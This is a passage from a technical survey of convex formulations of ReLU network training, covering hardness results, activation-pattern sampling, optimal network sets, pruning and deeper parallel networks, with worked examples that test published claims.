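Their proof shows how a shortage of neurons makes training hard. It uses what they call levees, which are strips of the plane where the output rises from 0 to 1, stays there, and falls back to 0. A levee has four creases, so it takes four neurons. The training points force each levee to run at one of a few angles, which encode the choices in a logic puzzle. A network with just enough neurons for the levees can fit the data exactly only if the puzzle has a solution. A wider network can fit the data without levees, and with n neurons it can fit any consistent data. Because the proof uses a target error of zero, it also shows that coming within any fixed factor of the smallest error is NP-hard.

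Pilanci and Ergen's objective includes weight decay, and their network must have at least m* neurons, where m* is at most n + 1. Zeger and Pilanci credit weight decay with overcoming the hardness, but width also matters, because a network with fewer than m* neurons may not reach the convex optimum.

Brand, Ganian and Rocton (2026), in *New Complexity-Theoretic Frontiers of Tractability for Neural Network Training*, give a polynomial-time algorithm for exact training without weight decay when the network's size is fixed and only the data set grows. It works for networks of any depth in which each hidden neuron feeds only one other neuron. They rescale the network so that every such outgoing weight is 1 or −1. The algorithm then tries every way the neurons could split the training points and solves a convex quadratic problem for each. The exponent of n in the running time grows in proportion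 to d × w × 2ʷ, where w is the number of neurons, so the algorithm is mainly of theoretical interest.

It is still unknown whether a polynomial-time algorithm exists for every network of fixed size. Brand and colleagues avoid the problem by making a separate copy of each neuron for every neuron it feeds. Their algorithm can train this enlarged network, which can compute everything the original could. But the copies may have different weights after training, and then the trained network no longer fits the original architecture.

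| Source | Network | Weight decay | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Froese and Hertrich | One hidden layer, fewer neurons than training points | No | NP-hard with two inputs |
| Brand and colleagues | Fixed size, each hidden neuron feeds one other | No | Polynomial in the number of training points |
| Pilanci and Ergen | One hidden layer, at least m* neurons | Yes | Polynomial for data of fixed rank |

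Pilanci and Ergen also say that the cost must grow exponentially with the number of inputs unless NP-hard problems have fast algorithms. They cite a proof by Boob and colleagues, which Froese and Hertrich describe as covering networks with two hidden neurons and a ReLU on the output, in the case of zero training error. That proof alone doesn't rule out a faster method for wide networks with weight decay.

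### The data zonotope

The patterns also correspond to the corners of a polytope. Ergen and Pilanci define the data zonotope as the set of all sums

u₁x₁ + u₂x₂ + … + uₙxₙ, with every uᵢ between 0 and 1.

The point of the zonotope furthest in a direction w maximises the sum of uᵢ(w·xᵢ), with each uᵢ between 0 and 1. The best choice is uᵢ = 1 where w·xᵢ is positive and uᵢ = 0 where it is negative, which is the activation pattern of a neuron with weights w. The sum of the training points that activate the neuron is a corner of the zonotope, and every w in the same chamber gives the same corner. The maximum is the sum of max(0, w·xᵢ), so the zonotope's support function at w is the neuron's total output over the training data.

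For the points (2, 2), (3, 3) and (1, 0), the zonotope is a parallelogram:

| Training points that are on | Corner | Angle of the chamber | Share of all directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| all three | (6, 5) | 135° | 37.5% |
| (2, 2) and (3, 3) | (5, 5) | 45° | 12.5% |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 45° | 12.5% |
| none | (0, 0) | 135° | 37.5% |

### Sampling patterns at random

Pilanci and Ergen suggest drawing weight vectors from a standard Gaussian distribution and including only the patterns that these vectors produce. A Gaussian vector drawn this way is equally likely to point in any direction, so the last column of the table gives the probability of drawing each pattern.

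Ergen and Pilanci calculate how many draws are enough to find every pattern with probability 1 − ε. If the rarest pattern has probability θ, the number is (1/θ) log(P/ε). With θ = 0.125, P = 4 and ε = 0.01, this gives 48 draws. (Their illustration of this example gives the smallest angle as π/4 radians, but the formula needs it as a share of the full circle.)

The probabilities of the P patterns add up to 1, so the rarest has a probability of at most 1/P. The formula therefore gives at least P log(P/ε) draws, which makes finding every pattern by sampling impractical when there are trillions of them. Sampling helps only if a small selection of patterns gives nearly as good a network as the full set.

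One guarantee of this kind applies when the patterns come from a rank-k approximation of the data. Ergen and Pilanci prove that, for suitable losses, using these patterns raises the objective by a factor of at most (1 + σ/β)², where σ is the (k + 1)th singular value of X and measures how much of the data the approximation leaves out. They expect the factor to be close to 1 in practice. But most of their experiments use β = 0.001, so σ must be below about 0.00005 to keep the factor under 1.1.

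Kim and Pilanci (2024), in *Convex Relaxations of ReLU Neural Networks Approximate Global Optima in Polynomial Time*, give a guarantee for random sampling itself. With high probability, the optimal value of the sampled program is at most C√(log 2n) times the true optimum, where C is a constant. They make three assumptions:

- The entries of X are independent standard Gaussian numbers.
- The ratio c = n/d is fixed and at least 1, and d is sufficiently large.
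- The network has at least m* neurons and at least 320(√c + 1)² log(n/δ), where a smaller δ makes failure less likely. The program samples half as many patterns as there are neurons.

The constants are large. For 1,000 examples with 1,000 inputs and δ = 0.01, the required width is about 14,700 neurons, although 1,001 would be enough to represent an exact optimum. The factors from the two main steps of the proof multiply to about 7,000, so the guarantee is very loose at this size.

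Sampling did much better in the experiments. With 300 examples and ten inputs, the full program would have roughly 30¹⁰ variables, but about 30 sampled patterns were enough to reach a good objective value. The theorem shows that the loss from sampling grows very slowly with n on Gaussian data. It does not cover real data, whose inputs are usually correlated.

### What gradient descent finds

Gradient descent adjusts the network's weights directly, without listing patterns. The convex program can still describe the networks that gradient descent produces. Ergen and Pilanci proved that, with weight decay, every stationary point of the training objective (a point where its gradient is zero) corresponds to a global optimum of a smaller convex program, which contains only the patterns that the network's neurons use. Wang, Lacotte and Pilanci had already proved a similar result for ReLUs.

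The main step is short. Let λ be the remaining errors, y − f(X), and take a neuron with nonzero weights w and α and pattern D. Setting the derivatives to zero gives

βw = αXᵀDλ and βα = w·XᵀDλ.

Taking the inner product of the first equation with w and substituting the second gives β‖w‖² = βα², so the neuron is balanced. The vector XᵀDλ therefore has length β and points in the direction of αw. These are the optimality conditions for a nonzero block in the group Lasso, and in a convex problem such conditions guarantee a global optimum.

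The theorem requires β to be positive and leaves out neurons whose weights are zero. When a training point lies exactly on a neuron's boundary, the ReLU has no derivative, so the proof allows any slope between 0 and 1 there. The network counts as Clarke stationary if some choice of these slopes makes the gradient zero.

In such cases, the smaller program may need an equation that keeps the training point on the boundary. Ergen and Pilanci argue that the usual inequalities are enough, but there is a counterexample. Take the training points (1, −1) and (0, 1), with targets 1.1 and 0.2 and β = 0.1. A single neuron with w = (1, 0) and α = 1 is Clarke stationary, and the second point lies on its boundary. Yet the objective falls if w₂ changes slightly in either direction, so the network is not optimal for either of the neighbouring patterns. It is optimal only if we hold w₂ at zero. Gradient descent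 is unlikely to end at such a point, so the exception probably matters little in practice.

A more serious limitation is that an optimum of the smaller program can be far from the best network. Suppose a network with two neurons trains on the two points of the hand-solved example, and both neurons start with negative inner weights. Neither neuron is on for the input 1, so that point doesn't affect their gradients, and training can settle on the single-neuron solution, which predicts 0 there. This solution is the best network for the one pattern it uses, but its objective is 0.695, compared with 0.29 for the best network overall. If the starting signs are random, the chance that every neuron starts negative is 1 in 4 for two neurons and 1 in 1,024 for ten.

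The dual constraint shows that the network is missing a neuron that is on for the input 1. The remaining errors are 1 and 0.1, and their inner product with the outputs of a unit neuron of this kind is 1, ten times the limit β. Pilanci and Ergen point out that the dual can bound how far any trained network is from the optimum. But checking the constraint exactly means searching every chamber, which is impractical when there are too many patterns to list.

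### Which patterns training selects

The theorem applies once training has settled on a set of patterns, but it does not predict which patterns those will be. Ergen and Pilanci compare gradient descent to an active-set method, which solves a large problem by working on a few variables at a time. Patterns enter and leave the set as neurons switch on or off at training points. The comparison is a helpful way to picture training, but it doesn't explain why only some patterns stay in the set.

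Kim and Pilanci prove more by also assuming that training changes fewer than half of the neurons' patterns and that those that change are a random selection. Under this assumption, a gradient method that converges to a stationary point on Gaussian data reaches, with high probability, an objective within a factor of C√(log 2n) of the optimum. Random starting weights give a random sample of patterns, so if training leaves most of these unchanged, the guarantee for sampled programs carries over to the final network.

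Kim and Pilanci checked how many patterns changed during gradient descent on random data and on MNIST, and found few enough changes to support the first part of the assumption. The second part is harder to accept, because training changes patterns in response to the targets. The assumption is most plausible when the weights stay close to their starting values, so the theorem is less useful for networks that learn by moving their boundaries a long way.

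Several common practices also take a network outside the stationary-point theorem:

- With early stopping, training ends before the gradient reaches zero.
- Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with a constant step size usually keeps moving around near a stationary point instead of settling on it.
- Without weight decay, any network that fits the data exactly is stationary, whether or not its weights are balanced.
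- Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each weight, has the same stationary points as gradient descent if weight decay is part of the objective, though it may reach a different one. Its variant AdamW shrinks the weights in a separate step, which changes where training can come to rest.

### Comparisons with SGD and Adam

Ergen and Pilanci tested how often SGD misses the optimum by running it ten times at each of three network widths on five training points on a line. With eight neurons, SGD often got stuck above the convex optimum, but more runs reached it with 15 and 50 neurons. They also compared SGD with solving the convex problem on 90 data sets from the UCI repository, a public collection, each with fewer than 5,000 examples. The gap in test performance narrowed as the networks became wider.

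Another experiment used 2,393 observations from heart recordings (ECGs). A network with 50 neurons predicted each voltage from the previous three. SGD's training objective stayed above the convex method's at every learning rate shown, and its test predictions were worse. A data matrix with 2,393 rows and rank 3 can have up to 5.7 million activation patterns, too many for the general-purpose solver in the experiment, so the convex method presumably used only a sample of them. Even so, the convex method's lower objective is evidence that SGD had not found the best network.

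Zeger and Pilanci report a test on New York Stock Exchange data, with 4,276 training samples and 1,770 validation samples. The networks predicted trading volume from the volume, market return and volatility of the previous five time steps. Adam and SGD with momentum each ran from five random starting points at several strengths of weight decay. The convex method had the lowest validation error overall, and its result did not depend on a starting point.

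They also reproduce a larger comparison on 400 UCI data sets, which measured how quickly each method came within a relative tolerance of 0.001 in training. SGD and Adam each ran 21 times per problem, using three starting points and seven step sizes, and only the best run counted. The convex solvers still performed better. The comparison is good evidence that convex training is more reliable on small problems, but it does not measure accuracy on new examples.

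The largest tests by Ergen and Pilanci used images. On CIFAR-10, a two-layer network with 4,096 neurons reached 54.2% test accuracy with ordinary training, and the convex model reached 56.9%. The figures were 20.0% and 26.8% on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and 90.0% and 90.6% on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images.

These image results are weak evidence of how close SGD came to the network's own optimum. The convex model had a separate linear model for each class, pattern and sign, so on CIFAR10 it had about 252 million parameters, compared with 12.6 million in the network. It also used sampled patterns and a different penalty on the outer weights, and it replaced the chamber constraints with a penalty for violating them. The patterns that worked best on CIFAR10 came from random convolutional filters, which gave the convex model information about the structure of images that the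 ordinary network lacked. The convex model was also trained with SGD or a similar method, because the problem was too large for a standard convex solver.

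## How optimal weights depend on the training points

The group Lasso program specifies which training points activate each neuron, but a solver still has to find the weights inside each chamber. In some cases, we can list before training a finite set of neurons from which an optimal network can be built. Each of these neurons is determined by a few training points.

### One input: hinges at the training points

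Take a network with one input and one hidden layer, and suppose that weight decay does not charge for biases. After balancing, each neuron is a hinge, max(0, x − p) or max(0, p − x), multiplied by a coefficient z, and it costs β|z|. Pilanci (2024), in *From Complexity to Clarity*, shows that hinges with p at a training input are enough. Training becomes an ordinary Lasso with 2n features and a free constant t:

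minimise ½ Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² + β Σⱼ (|aⱼ| + |bⱼ|), where f(x) = t + Σⱼ aⱼ max(0, x − xⱼ) + Σⱼ bⱼ max(0, xⱼ − x).

There are no chambers to list and no constraints. The network only needs as many neurons as the solution has nonzero coefficients.

To see why other hinges are unnecessary, put one at p = θa + (1 − θ)c, between neighbouring training inputs a and c. At every training input,

max(0, x − p) = θ max(0, x − a) + (1 − θ) max(0, x − c).

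We can split a hinge between two neighbouring training points into two hinges, one at each point, without changing the training predictions or the sum of the coefficients. A hinge outside the range of the data either matches a hinge at the nearest training point plus a constant on all the training points, or is zero at all of them.

Suppose the inputs are 0, 1 and 2 and the targets are 0, 0 and 1. As β goes to 0, the network must fit the targets exactly with the smallest total coefficient, and the single hinge max(0, x − 1) does this with a coefficient of 1. A hinge at p between 1 and 2 must rise to 1 over a shorter distance, so it needs a slope of 1/(2 − p), which is 2 at p = 1.5 and 10 at p = 1.9. Combining hinges can't bring the total below 1 either. The targets require f(0) − 2f(1) + f(2) = 1, and a hinge at p with coefficient 1 contributes 1 − |p − 1| if p is between 0 and 2, and nothing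 otherwise. The coefficients must therefore total at least 1, and they can total exactly 1 only if every hinge is at 1. The target at 0 then rules out the mirror image, max(0, 1 − x).

With β = 0.1 the picture is less tidy. The optimal predictions are 0, 0.1 and 0.9, and one solution of the Lasso is

f(x) = 0.1 max(0, x) + 0.7 max(0, x − 1).

But the network 0.8 max(0, x − 0.875) makes the same three predictions with the same objective value. It uses only one neuron and bends at x = 0.875, which is not a training point. Pilanci's theorem guarantees that some optimal network bends only at training inputs, but the narrowest optimal network may bend elsewhere.

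Penalising the biases changes this. A hinge at p has a weight of 1 and a bias of −p, or the same values with signs reversed, so its penalty grows by a factor of √(1 + p²). Boursier and Flammarion (2023), in *Penalising the biases in norm regularisation enforces sparsity*, prove that this factor makes the exact fit with the smallest penalty unique and gives it few kinks, whereas leaving the biases unpenalised allows fits with more kinks than necessary. The factor also pulls hinges away from the training inputs, so this penalty, unlike the one on weights alone, does not tie every hinge to a training point. Because √(1 + p²) is convex, a single hinge between two neighbouring training inputs has a smaller penalty than the pair of hinges it replaces. In the example, the penalty would be 1.063β for the single hinge at 0.875 and 1.090β for the pair at 0 and 1.

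### From hinges to signed distances

The hinge max(0, x − xⱼ) measures how far x lies to the right of a training point. Pilanci extends this to more inputs with the wedge product, which in two dimensions is

a ∧ b = a₁b₂ − a₂b₁.

The absolute value of a ∧ b is the area of the parallelogram with sides a and b, and a ∧ b is positive if the turn from a to b is anticlockwise. For example, (1, 0) ∧ (1, 2) = 2 and (1, 2) ∧ (1, 0) = −2.

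For a fixed training point a, the wedge product x ∧ a equals x·(a₂, −a₁), which is the pre-activation of a neuron whose weights (a₂, −a₁) are perpendicular to a. It is also the signed area of the parallelogram with sides x and a, so dividing it by the length of a gives the parallelogram's height, which is the signed distance from x to the line through the origin and a. The ReLU keeps positive distances and replaces negative ones with zero.

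A neuron with a bias can measure the distance to a line through any two training points a and b:

(x − b) ∧ (a − b) / ‖a − b‖.

If a = (3, 1), b = (1, 1) and x = (2, 4), this is −6/2 = −3, so x is 3 units from the line through a and b, and the neuron is off. Swapping a and b gives a neuron that outputs 3. In both cases the weights are perpendicular to a − b.

With d inputs, volumes replace areas. A neuron without a bias measures the distance to the hyperplane through the origin and d − 1 training points, and its weights are perpendicular to those points. With a bias, the hyperplane passes through d training points and the weights are perpendicular to their differences. Training is again a Lasso, which selects a few of these distances and takes their weighted sum. There are many candidate distances. For 100 points with three inputs and no bias, 4,950 pairs of points with two sides each give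 9,900 features, almost the same as the bound of 9,902 on the number of arrangement patterns.

### Exact for an l1 penalty, approximate for weight decay

With several inputs, Pilanci's result is exact if the penalty measures each neuron's inner weights by their l1 norm before squaring. The dual constraint limits the largest value of a linear function over the weight vectors in a chamber with norm at most 1. Under the l1 norm these vectors form a polytope, so the function reaches its maximum at a corner. At a corner other than the origin, d − 1 independent equations hold, each of the form w·xᵢ = 0 or wₖ = 0. Some optimal network therefore uses only neurons whose weight vectors are perpendicular to d − 1 independent vectors, each a training point or a coordinate axis. A weight vector perpendicular to an axis gives that input zero weight, so s − 1 training points are enough to fix a neuron that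 uses only s inputs.

Ordinary weight decay uses the Euclidean length, so the set has a curved side and the largest value can occur away from any corner. In the earlier example with training points (4, −1), (0, 1) and (−4, −1), one neuron of the optimal network has weights (0.8, 0.6). The dot products of this weight vector with the three points are 2.6, 0.6 and −3.8, so it is not perpendicular to any of them. The best network built from Pilanci's distances reaches an objective of 1.35 on these data, while the optimum is 1.09.

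For weight decay, Pilanci proves that the distances give an objective of at most 1/(1 − ε) times the optimum if any two unit vectors in the same chamber are at most ε < 1 apart. The widest chamber in the example spans 76 degrees and contains unit vectors 1.23 apart, so the guarantee doesn't apply. More data make the chambers narrower. For Gaussian data, ε is at most 9(d/n)^¼ with high probability, and Pilanci says that a sharper analysis would reduce the 9 to 1. Even with the smaller constant, 100,000 examples are needed to guarantee an objective within 11% of the optimum for a network with ten inputs. Zeger and Pilanci's statement that optimal weights are orthogonal to training data is exact for the l1 penalty, but under weight decay it describes a network that is only close to optimal.

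Under weight decay, a neuron with a positive outer weight points along the sum of the training points that turn it on, each multiplied by its remaining error. This follows from the equations for a stationary point. *Optimal Sets and Solution Paths of ReLU Networks* (Mishkin and Pilanci, 2023) adds a correction for points on the edge of the neuron's chamber. For the neuron above, the sum is 0.1 × (4, −1) + 0.4 × (0, 1) = (0.4, 0.3), which has the same direction as (0.8, 0.6). The common view that a neuron aligns with the inputs it responds to is therefore closer to the truth under weight decay than the perpendicular picture with which Pilanci challenges it. However, a neuron points away from inputs whose errors have the opposite sign.

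### The set of optimal networks

All solutions of the group Lasso program make the same training predictions. If two solutions made different training predictions, their average would have a lower squared error and no higher penalty, so neither could be optimal. Mishkin and Pilanci also show that each block has the same direction in every solution that uses it. Only the lengths can vary, and they must satisfy linear equations that keep the training predictions fixed. The set of solutions is therefore a polytope. Converting blocks into weights takes square roots of the lengths, which turns the polytope into a curved surface.

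A small case with no biases shows how much freedom this can leave. Let the training points be x₁ = (1, 0) and x₂ = (−0.5, 0.866), which are unit vectors 120 degrees apart. Both targets are 1.1, and β = 0.1. Two optimal networks are

- max(0, x₁·x) + max(0, x₂·x),
- 2 max(0, u·x), where u = x₁ + x₂ = (0.5, 0.866).

Both networks predict 1 for each training point, and both have an objective of 0.21. The dual bound with λ = (0.1, 0.1) is also 0.21, so no network can have a lower objective. Any weighted average of the two functions is also optimal. For the new input u, however, the two-neuron network predicts 1 and the one-neuron network predicts 2, so minimizing the training objective does not determine the prediction at u.

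Mishkin and Pilanci call a solution minimal if no other solution uses only some of its blocks. A solution is minimal exactly when its neurons' outputs on the training data are linearly independent, so a minimal network has at most n neurons. The minimal solutions are also the corners of the polytope. Minimal networks can differ in width. Both networks above are minimal, although one is twice as wide as the other, so Zeger and Pilanci's description of a minimal model as an optimal network of minimum width is not always correct. Mishkin and Pilanci prove that all minimal networks have the same width, but only under an extra condition on the data.

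Their pruning algorithm can turn any optimal network into a minimal one. Suppose the neurons' outputs qᵢ on the training data satisfy Σ cᵢqᵢ = 0, where at least one cᵢ is positive. Multiplying each neuron's block of weights by 1 − scᵢ leaves the predictions unchanged for any s. Until a block reaches zero, the penalty changes in proportion to s. It must therefore stay constant, or a small positive or negative s would improve on the optimum. We can then increase s from zero until a block reaches zero, remove that neuron, and repeat until the remaining outputs are linearly independent.

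Mishkin and Pilanci prune further by removing neurons whose outputs the others can nearly reproduce and adjusting the remaining weights by least squares. This gave higher test accuracy than removing neurons at random or removing those with the smallest weights or gradients, both on all five UCI data sets they plotted and on two tasks that each separated a pair of CIFAR-10 classes. On one UCI set, accuracy was about 40 percentage points higher than when they removed the neurons with the smallest weights.

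They also measured how much test accuracy varies among optimal networks on ten UCI classification tasks. The reported gap between the best and worst networks was at least 14 percentage points on eight of the ten. On a data set about horses with colic, accuracy ranged from 59% to 85%. These gaps overstate the practical gain from choosing well, because one of the networks was chosen using the test data. Choosing by validation error never gave a higher median accuracy than choosing the solution with the smallest sum of squared block coefficients, and on eight tasks it gave a lower one. Still, all these networks have the same training objective value, so the objective alone does not explain why a particular network generalises well.

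A different penalty can force the narrowest solution, but it makes the problem non-convex. In *Global Minimizers of ℓᵖ-Regularized Objectives Yield the Sparsest ReLU Neural Networks*, Nakhleh and Nowak (2025) penalise the absolute values of the weights raised to a power p between 0 and 1. They prove that the networks that minimise their objective are exactly the sparsest ones that fit the data. In the one-input example, such a penalty on the coefficients would favour the single hinge, because 0.8ᵖ is less than 0.1ᵖ + 0.7ᵖ for any p between 0 and 1.

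### Can training points explain a neuron?

Pilanci argues that these formulas make neurons interpretable, and compares the result to a support vector machine, a classifier defined by a weighted combination of training examples. The argument has three steps:

1. A few training points determine each neuron of an optimal network.
2. We can identify those points from the weights of a trained network.
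3. Naming the points therefore explains what the neuron does.

The first step is weaker because the optimal network may not be unique. For the inputs 0, 1 and 2 with β = 0.1, one optimal network has hinges at the training points 0 and 1, and another has its only hinge at 0.875. We can still describe whichever network we have, but the points we name depend partly on which solution the solver returned.

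The second step assumes that training ends near an optimum of the right form, and the evidence from networks with one input is mixed. In *Gradient Dynamics of Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks*, Williams, Trager and colleagues (2019) found that hinges gather at training points for some scales of the starting weights, and that other scales produce smooth curves. According to *Shallow Univariate ReLu Networks as Splines* (2020), a training point can attract hinges, repel them or let them pass. *Mean-field Analysis of Piecewise Linear Solutions for Wide ReLU Networks* (2021) shows that very wide networks trained with slightly noisy gradient descent concentrate their kinks at no more than three places in each interval between training inputs, not necessarily at the interval's ends. In *Stable Minima Cannot Overfit in Univariate ReLU Networks* (2024), gradient descent with some step sizes left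 no hinge on any training input.

Pilanci's "polishing" procedure takes a trained neuron and finds the r − 1 training points with the smallest inner products with its weights, where r is the rank of the data. It replaces the weights with a vector perpendicular to those points, then refits the later layers. Polishing improved the accuracy of a four-layer network that classified images as aeroplanes or birds. It also reduced the errors of sufficiently wide networks that predicted Boston house prices or the next character of Wikipedia text.

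These gains are weak evidence that the original neurons were nearly perpendicular to special points. The comparisons cover both steps together, so refitting the later layers could explain some of the improvement. For the house prices, Pilanci also reports that many normalised inner products were already between 0.001 and 0.01. But with 13 inputs and 400 training points in random directions, about a dozen inner products would fall below 0.01 by chance. Polishing does make the description true of the new network, which could replace the old one.

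The last step depends heavily on the input dimension. If 784-pixel images have full rank, it takes 783 of them to fix one neuron without a bias, so the explanation replaces 784 weights with a list of 783 images. The neuron outputs zero on all of these images, so they locate its boundary, but a reader would still have to work out what lies on the active side.

The formula also takes a lot of computation in high dimensions. In *Randomized Geometric Algebra Methods for Convex Neural Networks*, Wang, Kim and colleagues (2024) therefore projected their data to 100 dimensions, then computed vectors perpendicular to randomly chosen training points and used them to sample arrangement patterns. With two inputs, this method makes all 2n patterns equally likely, whereas Gaussian sampling on Gaussian data gives the rarest pattern a probability of only about 1/n². On text embeddings, heart recordings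 and handwritten digits, test accuracy varied less between runs than with AdamW, especially when training data were scarce. However, the chosen points only supplied the patterns, and a convex program then set the weights. The experiments therefore support the formula more as a sampling method than as an explanation of the optimal weights.

Training points are more promising as explanations when a neuron has few inputs. Eight image patches determine a 3 × 3 convolutional filter without a bias, which is few enough for a person to inspect. In a larger network, the l1 penalty can leave a neuron with few nonzero weights. If three remain, two training points determine the neuron's direction, and a reader can compare them on those three inputs.

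## Convex formulations of deeper networks

The convex programs described so far train networks with one hidden layer. One step of the argument fails with a second hidden layer, and the fix changes both the architecture and the penalty. As before, the output layer counts as a layer, so a "three-layer" network has two hidden layers.

### Why the same dual leaves a gap

The difficulty appears even without ReLUs. If a three-layer linear network maps each of the training inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) exactly to itself, the product W₁W₂W₃ of its weight matrices must be the identity matrix.

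*Parallel Deep Neural Networks Have Zero Duality Gap* (Wang, Ergen and Pilanci, 2021) looks for the smallest weights that achieve such a fit. It limits the size of the first layer, measured as the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and here the limit is 1. As in the two-layer derivation, each neuron of the last hidden layer has incoming weights of length at most 1, and the quantity to minimize is the total length of the neurons' outgoing weights. The first layer has to pass on both coordinates, and it does best by multiplying each by 1/√2. The later layers must compensate with a factor of √2 in each direction, so the minimum is 2√2, or about 2.83.

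The dual gives a lower bound of only 2. Its constraint covers every neuron that the last hidden layer could contain, paired with every first layer of size 1 that could feed it. The first layer can use its whole size on the first coordinate for one neuron and on the second coordinate for another, but in a real network all these neurons share one first layer.

For L layers with the same limit, Wang and colleagues' formulas give

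(σ₁^(2/L) + σ₂^(2/L) + …)^(L/2) for the true minimum and σ₁ + σ₂ + … for the bound,

where the σs are the singular values of the linear map that the network has to compute. With two layers these are equal. In the example both singular values are 1, so the minimum is 2^(L/2), which is 32 for ten layers, while the bound stays at 2.

Wang and colleagues state that the gap disappears when the singular values are all equal, but the example contradicts this. Their formulas agree only when exactly one singular value is nonzero, as with a single output. Zeger and Pilanci's remark that standard networks have a gap even with linear activations therefore holds only when there are several outputs. For standard ReLU networks, Wang and colleagues prove that the gap is zero with three layers, one output and rank-1 data, but they do not calculate it in general.

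Wang and colleagues solve the deep linear problem in closed form, despite its duality gap, by giving each layer the Lth root of every singular value. *Exact Convex Reformulations of Linear Neural Networks via Completely Positive Lifting* (2026) finds an exact convex form for deep linear networks without weight decay. The size of this form does not depend on the depth or the number of examples. However, an older method, reduced-rank regression, already finds the best predictor directly, so the paper describes the value of the new form as mainly structural.

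### What parallel branches supply

A parallel network consists of several deep networks, or branches, that take the same input and add their outputs. Two branches close the gap in the example, one reproducing the first coordinate and the other the second. Each has its own first layer of size 1 and contributes 1 to the objective, so the total is 2, which matches the bound.

A standard network could compute the same function by putting both first layers into one matrix and setting the weights between the branches to zero, but that matrix would have size √2, above the limit. The parallel architecture therefore gives each branch its own limit on weight size without adding new functions. Duality also requires these separate limits, because taking the dual twice adds weighted averages to the set of possible outputs, and a weighted average of two deep networks is a parallel network with two branches.

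The penalty has to change as well. If the layers of a three-layer branch have sizes a, b and c, with product s, the ordinary weight decay penalty is at least (3/2)s^(2/3). This minimum is not a convex function of s, and splitting a branch into two equal halves would raise it by 26%. Wang and colleagues replace the squares with Lth powers, which for three layers gives a minimum penalty of (3/2)s, so splitting a branch leaves it unchanged. They prove that, with this penalty, the duality gap is zero for parallel ReLU networks of any depth, provided there are enough branches. The number needed is at most the number of examples times the number of outputs, plus one.

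### The three-layer program

*Global Optimality Beyond Two Layers* (Ergen and Pilanci, 2021) derived an explicit convex program for three-layer parallel networks. It applied weight decay to the last two layers, limited the norm of each branch's first-layer weights to 1, and allowed only one neuron in each branch's second layer. *Path Regularization* (Ergen and Pilanci, 2021) removed these restrictions.

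Suppose a branch has first-layer weight vectors wᵢ, a weight vᵢⱼ from first-layer neuron i to second-layer neuron j, and outer weights αⱼ. The path penalty for this branch is

β √( Σᵢⱼ ‖wᵢ‖² vᵢⱼ² αⱼ² ).

The path penalty multiplies the squared weights along every path from input to output, adds up the products, and takes the square root. Doubling a neuron's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones leaves every product unchanged, so this rescaling doesn't affect the penalty, whereas weight decay has to balance the two sets of weights. Doubling a branch's output doubles its penalty, and the zero-gap result requires this proportionality.

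With one second-layer neuron per branch, the program follows from the merging argument for two-layer networks. We multiply the sizes of vᵢ and α into the first-layer weights to get uᵢ = |α||vᵢ|wᵢ, and write sᵢ for the sign of vᵢ. Let Dᵢ be the arrangement pattern of first-layer neuron i and E that of the second-layer neuron. If α is positive, the branch's outputs on the training data are

E(s₁D₁Xu₁ + s₂D₂Xu₂ + …),

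and if α is negative they have the opposite sign. The weights must satisfy

(2Dᵢ − I)Xuᵢ ≥ 0 for every i, and (2E − I)(s₁D₁Xu₁ + s₂D₂Xu₂ + …) ≥ 0.

These conditions are linear once we fix the patterns and signs. The allowed weights therefore form a convex cone, and the outputs are linear inside it. If two branches have the same patterns and signs, adding their vectors uᵢ gives one branch with the same combined outputs, without increasing the penalty. An optimal network therefore needs at most one branch for each combination of patterns and signs.

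Training thus becomes a group Lasso with one block for each choice of first-layer patterns, second-layer pattern and signs. A block U contains all the vectors uᵢ of a branch and adds a penalty of β times the square root of the sum of its squared entries. To recover a branch from a nonzero block, we use the uᵢ as first-layer weights, the signs sᵢ as second-layer weights, and 1 or −1 as the outer weight.

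Ergen and Pilanci criticise their earlier version because a single second-layer neuron limits what each branch can express. Their newer theorem allows m₂ such neurons per branch, but the added generality is mostly formal, because the neurons are identical copies in the optimal network it constructs. Spreading a branch's output over m₂ copies divides its path penalty by √m₂, so widening the second layer has the same effect as reducing β.

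They also describe standard networks and ResNets, which have connections that skip layers, as special cases of parallel networks. A standard network is a parallel network with one branch, but the theorem requires enough branches to reach the convex optimum and doesn't guarantee that one is enough.

### How the second layer cuts chambers

A small example shows what second-layer patterns add. Let the training inputs be −1, 0 and 1, and consider a branch that computes

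max(0, max(0, ax + b) − max(0, cx + d)).

Suppose the first inner neuron is on for the inputs 0 and 1, and the second is on only for 1. These two patterns restrict (a, b) to one chamber and (c, d) to another. The outer neuron's total is then 0 at the input −1, b at 0, and a + b − c − d at 1. Since b is positive, the outer neuron is on at 0, but its state at 1 depends on whether a + b is larger than c + d. The training point 1 therefore cuts the pair of chambers into two subchambers:

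- If a + b > c + d, the outer neuron is on for 0 and 1.
- If a + b < c + d, it is on for 0 alone.

In the second case, the branch fits a linear model to the middle training point without affecting the other two. No first-layer neuron could do this, because its total at 0 is the average of its totals at −1 and 1, so it cannot be positive only at 0. This is what Zeger and Pilanci mean when they say that depth tailors linear models more locally. The program includes such blocks, and the penalty determines whether the optimal network uses them.

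Subchambers, like chambers, lie in weight space, so they differ from the linear regions of the finished network, which lie in input space. With a = 1, b = 0.5, c = 4 and d = −2, the branch bends at the inputs −0.5, 0.5 and about 0.83. Increasing b to 0.6 moves the first bend to −0.6 and the last to about 0.87. This changes the linear regions, but the weights stay in the same subchamber because no neuron has switched on or off at any training point.

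### The size of the program

For a fixed choice of first-layer patterns and signs, the second-layer total is linear in the m₁ vectors uᵢ, which together have up to r × m₁ independent directions, where r is the rank of the data. The earlier bound therefore applies to the number of second-layer patterns with r × m₁ in place of r, and it grows like n^(r m₁). With 100 training points of rank 3 and three first-layer neurons, n^(r m₁) is 10¹⁸.

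This figure omits some constants and the choices of first-layer patterns and signs. The exact binomial formula gives a smaller bound of about 3.7 × 10¹¹ second-layer patterns for each of these choices. But each of the three first-layer neurons has up to 9,902 patterns and two signs, which makes up to about 7.8 × 10¹² choices, so the program could need up to 2.9 × 10²⁴ combinations. Ergen and Pilanci's full formula includes the first-layer choices and has the exponent 2rm₁, although they summarise the exponent as rm₁.

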